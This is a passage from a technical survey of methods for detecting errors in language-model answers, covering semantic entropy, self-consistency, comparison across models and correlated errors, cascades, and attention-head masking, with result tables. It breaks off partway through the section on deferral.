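Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published the best-known test, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in *Nature*. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

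The researchers used six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Some of the datasets came with reference passages, which the researchers left out because the models made too few errors to study when given them. For each question, they scored one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and computed the entropy from ten more sampled at a temperature of 1.

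Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an error AUROC of 0.790. Three other methods scored lower:

- Ordinary entropy over wordings scored 0.691.
- P(True) scored 0.698. It shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether the main one is true, and uses the probability of the reply "true".
- A classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer was right scored 0.687.

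Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. A score of 0.79 still means that a random wrong answer looks safer than a random right one about one time in five.

Some of the mistakes came from how the method grouped answers. One model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Whether an exact date counts as a different answer from the year alone depends on why someone is asking.

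### Majority agreement and SelfCheckGPT

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, also samples several answers but returns the most common one. The share of samples that give that answer serves as a confidence score, which is 0.6 in the Canberra example. The score doesn't depend on how the remaining answers are distributed. If six of ten answers agree, it is 0.6 whether the other four are identical or all different, but the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats if they are identical and 1.23 if they all differ. Self-consistency is simplest when answers are numbers or option letters, because software can match them exactly.

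SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues proposed in 2023, checks each sentence of a long response against other responses sampled from the same model, and treats sentences they do not support as suspect. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, includes a simple version based on word counts, which gives a word a low probability if neither it nor a close synonym is common in the samples. This version can flag a name the model invented once, but not one it invents every time.

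### When a model repeats the same false answer

All of these methods miss errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* study, and warned that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They sampled 15 answers per question and called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

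Part of that gap comes from the design, because the researchers sorted the errors by whether the samples agreed, which is almost what semantic entropy measures. A score below 0.5 is also unsurprising, since right answers sometimes vary and these errors hardly ever do. The results for methods that do not compare samples are more informative. Average token probability scored 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors and P(True) scored 0.53 to 0.75, both well below their scores on other errors, so these methods also tend to miss self-consistent errors.

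How much this weakness matters depends on how common such errors are. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore be unable to find a growing share of their remaining mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues had concluded that confabulations were a main category of error, but their evidence came from models released in 2023.

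Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models on 200 questions that require looking up several facts. When the system answered only if three runs agreed, it answered 54–62% of the questions and was right on 87–88% of those, so about one unanimous answer in eight was wrong. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points higher than with single runs, which implies that the rule failed to filter out roughly a quarter to a half of the errors.

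The rate can be much higher on harder questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some of the agreement came from the position of the multiple-choice options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. The 48% is only a rough figure because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions.

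Questions that people often get wrong are a likely source of repeated errors, because the training text contains the same mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.58.

### Models that reason before answering

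Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Once the chain reaches a conclusion, the final answer is nearly fixed, so a high probability for its tokens is weak evidence that the model would reach the same conclusion on another run. To check, the software has to sample the whole chain again.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared two uncertainty estimates on three reasoning models and 17 tasks. One was agreement with the majority answer, and the other was the numerical confidence that the model stated with its answer. With several runs, they averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the majority answer. The table shows the error AUROC for each estimate and for their simple average.

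| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs | Both, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, agreement was worse than stated confidence at ranking errors for the same number of runs. With two runs, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so it ranks answers only coarsely. But combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs worked better than using either alone over eight. In a separate comparison using one of the models, agreement was much worse at ranking errors with long reasoning than with short reasoning.

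Althoubi's experiment suggests why. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning chain, using the same weights. Althoubi took eight samples per problem from two of these models on five benchmarks and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of four wrong answers are identical, for instance, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5. Turning on reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger.

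Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the remaining errors fall on different problems, which complicates the comparison. When Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the chance of matching still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A rule that sends disagreements to a reviewer would have fewer errors to find in a reasoning model, but would probably miss a larger share of them.

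Althoubi found that when the smaller Qwen3 model ran with reasoning off, answers with higher token probabilities were more likely to be right, but with reasoning on they were less likely to be right. An engineer who set a probability threshold in one mode and used it in the other would send the wrong cases to people.

Longer reasoning can also remove a model's justified doubt. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after brief reasoning but answered incorrectly after longer reasoning. The model's text was hesitant at first and grew more confident as it added invented details.

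Such hesitation may be a useful sign of error. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that entropy measured along the reasoning chain detected errors better than the entropy of the answer. It still missed cases in which the model settled quickly on something false. On one benchmark, 11 of 34 wrong "yes" answers had a lower chain entropy than the typical correct "yes".

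### Long answers and agents

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim. Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace, disagree on the career and cover different events, so neither entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. They tested this on 150 claims GPT-4 had made about 21 little-known people. Semantic entropy ranked false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. However, the claims left after discarding the 20% rated most doubtful were slightly more accurate with P(True).

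Without such a step, the estimate can fail on long answers. *UMAS* (2026) applied standard semantic entropy to systems of several language models that write long analyses together. With Llama 4 Scout, the average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. The proposed remedy is to compare only the final answers, which works when the text has a short final answer, but an essay or a summary may not have one. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) also attributes poor results on open-ended tasks to the narrow definition of "same meaning" that the grouping requires.

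Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, raise the same difficulty. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 ten times on each task in three simulated settings (a household, a set of apps and an online shop). They tested how well several scores separated the tasks that an agent completed in at least half its runs from the rest. Semantic entropy over whole sequences of actions had an average AUROC of 0.632 and was close to guessing on the app tasks. Two runs count as different if one contains a single extra step, so harmless variation is counted as uncertainty.

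Ma and colleagues instead compared actions taken in the same situation, even if one run reached it earlier than another. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a counter. Only 20 of the 45 pairs of runs agreed at that point, a score of 0.44, but all ten runs later took the same steps and succeeded. Averaged over all the situations in a task, with more weight on those that more runs reached, this measure had an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for the agents' stated confidence. The measure was weaker on the shopping tasks, at 0.64 to 0.72, partly because some agents failed every time in much the same way.

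Stated confidence does not always work as well. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked agents to state their confidence at points during a run and found that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Ma and colleagues asked agents to assess whole runs, which may be easier.

### The cost, and estimates from a single run

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer. Grouping them adds less, because a small model can do the comparisons and each new answer needs checking against only one member of each group. Yarin Gal, who worked on both semantic entropy papers, told the University of Oxford that the extra computation was worth it where reliability matters. That is easier to accept for a one-sentence answer than for a reasoning model, which may generate far more text. Del and colleagues allowed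 up to 60,000 tokens per run, so their finding that two runs plus stated confidence beat eight runs of either estimate could save a lot of computation. Repeating an agent's task also requires resetting its environment between runs, which is simple in a simulated shop but not when the agent sends real emails.

Kossen and colleagues at Oxford tried to avoid repeated sampling with semantic entropy probes, described in The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations*. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The researchers compute semantic entropy by sampling answers to a set of questions, then train the probe to predict whether it will be high or low. The probe then needs only one run on each new question. However, a probe that predicts semantic entropy perfectly would still rate a false answer as safe if the model gives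 it repeatedly. Similarly, a model trained to reproduce dropout's spread in one pass shows no rise in uncertainty across a gap in the data.

Researchers can instead train a probe to predict whether the answer is right. *The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.77 to 0.92 for such probes on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy scored 0.58. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on features from 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities and internal activations. For one 7-billion-parameter model, these additions raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.871 to 0.908 on trivia questions and from 0.922 to 0.965 on questions about less famous subjects. The activations helped most with errors the model made confidently.

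These probes need labelled answers, and they may work less well on new kinds of questions. On self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different datasets. Adding a probe on a second language model's activations raised the score in every case.

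## Comparing answers from different language models

Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes every time, and these can be very common. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all the samples had the same meaning for between 39% and 99% of the questions answered incorrectly, depending on the dataset. A separately built model might not make the same mistake, so comparing the two models' answers could expose it. This works less well the more the models' errors overlap.

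### Measuring disagreement between models

The procedure resembles semantic entropy, except that the answers come from several models. Each model answers the question once or a few times, software matches the answers by meaning, and the amount of disagreement is the uncertainty estimate. Unlike a deep ensemble, this needs no extra training runs, because it uses models that different companies have already trained.

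Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate the uncertainty of one model by comparing its answers with those of $m$ models. If each model gives $n$ answers, and $s$ is the similarity of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{total uncertainty} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\big(r_k, r_j^{(i)}\big)$$

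where $r_k$ is an answer from the model under test and $r_j^{(i)}$ an answer from model $i$. Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, while three of four other models always say Canberra and one says Sydney. The first model never contradicts itself, so repeated sampling gives an uncertainty of 0, but the total uncertainty is 0.75.

The second model can score the first model's answer instead of writing its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run the second model once on the first model's answer and record the probability it gives each token. Their score is the perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a one-token answer with a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. This single run takes much less computation than generating a long answer.

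### Three models that are each wrong 10% of the time

If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of questions. If their errors are all on the same questions, all three are wrong on 10%. Comparing their answers can still reveal those errors if the wrong answers differ, but not if all three models give the same wrong answer.

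Real models fall between the two extremes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured the correlation between errors on five sets of mathematics and science questions. To predict joint failures, Liu assumes that each question has its own difficulty, which is the same for every model. If $e$ is the error rate and $\rho$ the error correlation, the chance that all $M$ models are wrong is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{ek+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

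With three models and an error rate of 10%, the measured correlations give these results:

| Source of the three answers | Error correlation | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0 | 0.1% |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 3.5% |
| Models from one family | 0.52 | 4.1% |
| One model sampled three times | 0.68 | 5.9% |
| Models whose errors coincide | 1 | 10% |

Replacing repeated samples with different models removes about two-fifths of the joint failures, but leaves 35 times as many as independent models would have.

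### How often models share a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Counting only those questions keeps accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards: Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

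| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but some are more tempting than others, so some of the excess agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Whatever the cause, comparing answers cannot reveal an error when both models give the same wrong answer.

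Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. For two models from different developers, the regression predicts a rate of 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above it. A panel made up of each company's best model will therefore tend to share more mistakes. Choosing different companies also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

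A third dataset gave a similar result. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the more accurate models differed from the human ratings in more similar ways. Such ratings are subjective, so this evidence is weaker.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

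The observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 0.813. Suppose both put all their probability on one option and get the same 10% of questions wrong. If they always choose the same wrong option, $\kappa$ is 1. If they always choose different wrong options, $\kappa$ is 0.46, and comparing their answers would reveal every error.

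Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Training on much the same text is a plausible reason, but neither they nor Kim and colleagues traced shared errors to training data.

Larger panels also make overlapping errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected under independence.

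Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 have 2.2 effective votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers. The reference labels were majority votes among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" reflect ambiguous items. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

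In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a less severe reduction, with ten models that judged other models' answers providing about 3.5 effective votes. They too found stronger dependence among the most accurate models.

### Gains over sampling one model

Overlapping errors limit the method, but it is still useful. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority was right on 90.9% of the items where the panel was unanimous and 63.1% of the others. In practice, the choice between asking several models and sampling one model repeatedly depends on which finds more errors for the same number of answers.

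Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. Using several models raised the average AUROC for detecting errors on all ten tasks, including by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers that a model repeated most consistently, the other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones, so the method also found errors that repeated sampling misses.

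The benefit for deferral was smaller. On HotpotQA, after removing the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with several models and 66.2% with one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was 73.0% with several models and 75.0% with one. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the limited gains on TruthfulQA to questions with more than one acceptable answer, but a misconception in every model's training text would have the same effect. Disagreement also worked poorly for summaries, because good summaries of the same article can differ.

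*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) examined how much error detection could improve using only one model's answers. A neural network trained to predict errors from the pattern of agreement among the model's samples did only slightly better than existing methods. Adding answers from a second model made better detection possible, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

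Xue and colleagues save computation by consulting a second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this accepts confident errors without checking them. The objection is strong, because the main reason to consult another model is to catch errors that the first model repeats every time.

Gorbett and Jana compared three estimates on school and university subjects (MMLU), trivia with and without a reference passage, and school arithmetic. The table gives the average error AUROC.

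| Estimate | MMLU | Trivia with passage | Trivia without passage | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from one model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Second model reads the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model writes its own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

The second model was more accurate than the first in all these pairs, which makes the method look better than it is. In one arithmetic pair, the first model was right 37% of the time and the second 90%. Disagreement was therefore strong evidence that the first model was wrong, although a user could simply have taken the second model's answer. On MMLU, however, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference to the results, so other differences between the models probably contributed too. On trivia with a passage, where two models were almost equally accurate, the method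 did worse than the first model's own token entropy. The second model's perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the entropy.

Liu tested stronger models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. They all gave the same answer on 85% of 500 mathematics problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On graduate-level science questions, there were only 26 unanimous answers, of which 20 (76.9%) were marked right. Liu found that two of the six marked wrong were also correct. In one of the other four, all the models gave an energy per mole where the reference answer gave it per gram.

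In one of Liu's results, agreement among one model's samples was better than agreement across different models at predicting whether the majority answer was right, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC on 30 competition problems. Majority voting across models was still more accurate. This does not directly contradict Hamidieh and colleagues, who were predicting errors in one model's answer. A vote across models has already corrected some of the errors that only one of them makes, and the remaining errors are harder to detect.

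### Passing cases to a stronger model or a person

In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes doubtful questions to a larger one. Gorbett and Jana used the larger model's perplexity to choose which MMLU questions to pass on. This recovered 80% of the accuracy gap between the two models, averaged over every possible number of passed questions. Using the small model's own entropy recovered 55%, and choosing at random would recover 50%.

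A system can also use disagreement to decide how many models to consult. Liu asked two models first and consulted the other two only when the first two disagreed. On the 500 mathematics problems, this matched the four-model panel's accuracy of 95.6% while using an average of 2.2 answers per problem. Only 3% of school arithmetic problems needed the full panel, compared with 60–70% of the competition and graduate-level science problems.

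Cascades of more than two models add little accuracy. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models. Those with two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than a single chosen model, but allowing more than two brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never more than 0.43 points. Bouchard's analysis suggests that confidence scores partly reflect difficulty that all the models share, so when the first model is unsure about a question, the next will often get it wrong too. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) uses this overlap by letting the small model decline some questions immediately, which saves the cost of asking a larger model that would probably decline them too.

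Language models can all give the same wrong answer, so people may need to check unanimous answers too. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* tested four models on extracting facts from brain-imaging papers. The most common answer matched the experts' answer 29.6% of the time when only two models agreed and 85.8% when all four did. Unanimous answers matched the experts' on 96.6% of simple items but only 38.1% of complex items about methods. If the models usually agreed on the complex items, a reviewer who read only the disputed ones would miss most of the errors.

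Disagreement can also waste reviewers' time. In *From API to Action*, four models extracted data from 67 clinical trials and agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment targeted. Their average accuracy on that item was still 94–99%, because most of the disagreement was about wording. Better matching of answers by meaning would remove many of these false alarms.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models labelling texts disagreed much more on the texts that also divided human labellers. When a text is ambiguous, another person's label may not settle the case. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to direct experts to the parts of the labelling instructions that need revision. The study first tried to create variety by asking models to imitate individual experts, but this changed the labels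 very little. Models from different companies varied much more, so the study used six models from six companies.

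## Switching off attention heads to test an answer

Unlike comparing answers from different models, unit ablation requires only one model, as long as the user can switch off parts of it. An answer that depends on one or two parts may be more doubtful than one that many parts support independently. A 2026 study tested this idea on the attention heads of language models.

### What an attention head does

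Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to each token's list.

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes

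$$\text{head}_h = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V_h$$

The queries $Q_h$, keys $K_h$ and values $V_h$ are three lists that the head derives from each token's numbers, and $d_h$ is the length of a query. For each token, the head multiplies the query by the key of every token up to that point to give each of those tokens a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies them by another weight matrix.

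Suppose a model reads "John travelled to the hallway. Mary journeyed to the bathroom. Where is John?" A head that puts most of its attention weight on "hallway" can carry information about that word to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. Switching off that head may change the answer to "bathroom" if no other head carries the same information, but it changes little if several do.

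### From studying units to testing answers

Researchers first used ablation to learn what a network's units do. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set the outputs of more and more units to zero and measured how quickly accuracy fell. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly or wholly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster.

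The same pattern appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new photographs withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new photographs.

Morcos and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class than to others, is a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablating the unit was only 0.10 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.43 in the CIFAR-10 networks. An experimenter therefore has to switch a unit off to find out whether a prediction depends on it.

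These measurements describe a whole network, but estimating uncertainty requires a number for each answer. Earlier research gave some reason to expect that switching off heads could provide one. Researchers had removed many heads from language models with little loss of accuracy, but had also found cases in which an important behaviour depended on a single head.

### Masking heads forty times

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, turned this into an uncertainty estimate for individual answers. It works as follows:

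1. The model answers the question once by greedy decoding.
2. The program runs the question and answer through the layers below a chosen layer and stores the result.
3. It switches off each head in the chosen layer with probability 0.15, runs the remaining layers and records the predicted probabilities at each token of the answer.
4. It repeats step 3 with new random masks until it has 40 sets of predictions.
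5. For each token, it computes the mutual information of the 40 predictions and reduces it if the competing words are similar. The average over the answer's tokens is the fragility score.

During the masked runs, the model recalculates how probable each possible token would have been at each point in the original answer, without generating any new text.

All the models tested have 32 heads per layer, and a mask switches off each head with probability 0.15, so it switches off 4.8 on average. The researchers wanted each head to be off at least once, since they could not otherwise detect that an answer depended on it. A particular head has a $0.85^{40}$, or 0.15%, chance of staying on in all 40 runs, so the chance that this happens to any of the 32 is below 5%. They also wanted to avoid damaging the model so badly that its predictions would change whatever the question. About 95% of masks switch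 off no more than eight heads, a quarter of the layer. Testing every pair of heads together would take about 410 runs, so with 40 runs the method can miss an answer that two heads support and that fails only when both are off.

The discount in step 5 deals with cases such as "sleep" and "sleeping", where masking changes the form of a word but not the meaning. If $\text{MI}_t$ is the mutual information at token $t$, the score for that token is

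$$u_t = \text{MI}_t\,(1-A_t)$$

The agreement $A_t$ is the average similarity of two words, each drawn from the predictions of a different masked run. Identical words have a similarity of 1, and the program calculates the similarity of other words from the weights the model uses to score them. Suppose there are two masked runs, one certain of "sleep" and the other certain of "sleeping", and the words have a similarity of 0.8. The mutual information is 0.69 nats, but the score is 0.14. If the words were "bedroom" and "garden", with a similarity of 0.2, the score would be 0.55.

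The agreement also falls when each run spreads its probability over unrelated words, even if all the runs make the same prediction. The discount therefore reflects some ordinary output uncertainty as well as word similarity.

### How head masking differs from MC dropout

Head masking and MC dropout both compare the predictions of one network under random masks, and both can use mutual information. Head masking switches off whole heads in a single layer, while MC dropout usually switches off individual units wherever the network used dropout in training. Many large language models are trained without dropout, so the Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout does not apply to them. Kim and colleagues do not treat their masked networks as draws from a posterior or claim to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

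Their score comes from the spread of outputs, as in MC dropout, although they contrast the two methods and describe theirs as measuring dependence on particular paths through the network. The methods differ in what they mask. Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another, which leads to the testable prediction that masking them should reveal most when the answer has to come from a supplied text. It should reveal less when the model recalls a fact from training, because other research suggests that transformers store such facts mainly in their feed-forward layers.

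### Four models and four tasks

Kim and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They used base models because the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant changes what the heads do.

Three tasks gave the model a text containing the answer. CoQA has questions about stories, SQuAD about encyclopedia passages, and BabiQA about where a character is after a series of simple movements. The fourth task, TriviaQA, supplied no text, so the model had to answer from memory. Software scored each answer by how well it matched the reference answer.

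The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of errors and 0 for a random one. "Single-run probability" is the probability the model gave to its whole answer. The last column shows the best of 17 existing methods for each row.

| Model | Task | Head masking | Single-run probability | Semantic entropy | Best of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | CoQA | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
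| Qwen3-4B | SQuAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | BabiQA | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | CoQA | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | SQuAD | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | BabiQA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
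| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | BabiQA | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | SQuAD | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | BabiQA | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On the tasks with a supplied text, head masking was clearly better than semantic entropy in five of the twelve comparisons and clearly worse in two. The other five showed no clear difference. Head masking's largest advantage, for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, came from an odd case in which 28.5% of the model's answers were blank.

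SQuAD fits the prediction less well than the other two tasks. It supplies the text, but head masking did worse than the best existing method with three of the four models. For two of those three, the best method was a score that combines attention weights with entropy from one ordinary run and needs no masking. One possible reason for head masking's weaker results is that SQuAD answers are longer, with a median of 18 tokens compared with 3 or 4 for the other tasks, and averaging over many tokens can hide one fragile word. In a test with Qwen3-4B, using the highest token score instead of the average made the extra information in the fragility score more useful for detecting errors.

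The results also depend on which layer the program masks. Kim and colleagues tried four depths and chose the layer about 60% of the way up through the network because it had the best overall results on these same tasks. The choice was stable when they repeated it on random halves of the data. But on BabiQA, Qwen3-8B's score without the similarity discount fell from 0.78 to 0.48 when they moved the mask from 70% to 80% of the way up.

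### Confident but fragile answers

A new uncertainty estimate is most useful if it finds wrong answers that the model gave a high probability. To look for these, Kim and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's answers at the median single-run probability and again at the median fragility score. On BabiQA, 31% of the confident but fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the confident and robust ones. In one kind of error, the model confidently answered "bedroom" and most masked runs repeated it, but a minority gave the correct answer, "garden".

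Confident answers still differ in probability, and the fragile ones may simply be less probable, so this gap alone does not show that fragility adds information. The researchers therefore removed the part of the fragility score that single-run probability and entropy could predict, and tested whether the remainder still detected errors. Its error AUROC was 0.59 on BabiQA and 0.55 on CoQA, but 0.50 on TriviaQA, which is no better than guessing, even though TriviaQA had a larger gap of 28 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.51, and the CoQA result could have been chance. Head masking therefore adds a little information when there is a supplied text. BabiQA is the most favourable example, because the researchers chose it for close study after finding that head masking had its largest advantage there.

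They then tried a simple deferral rule. They kept the half of the answers with the highest single-run probability. Of those, they dropped the half with the highest fragility scores. For comparison, they dropped the same number by entropy.

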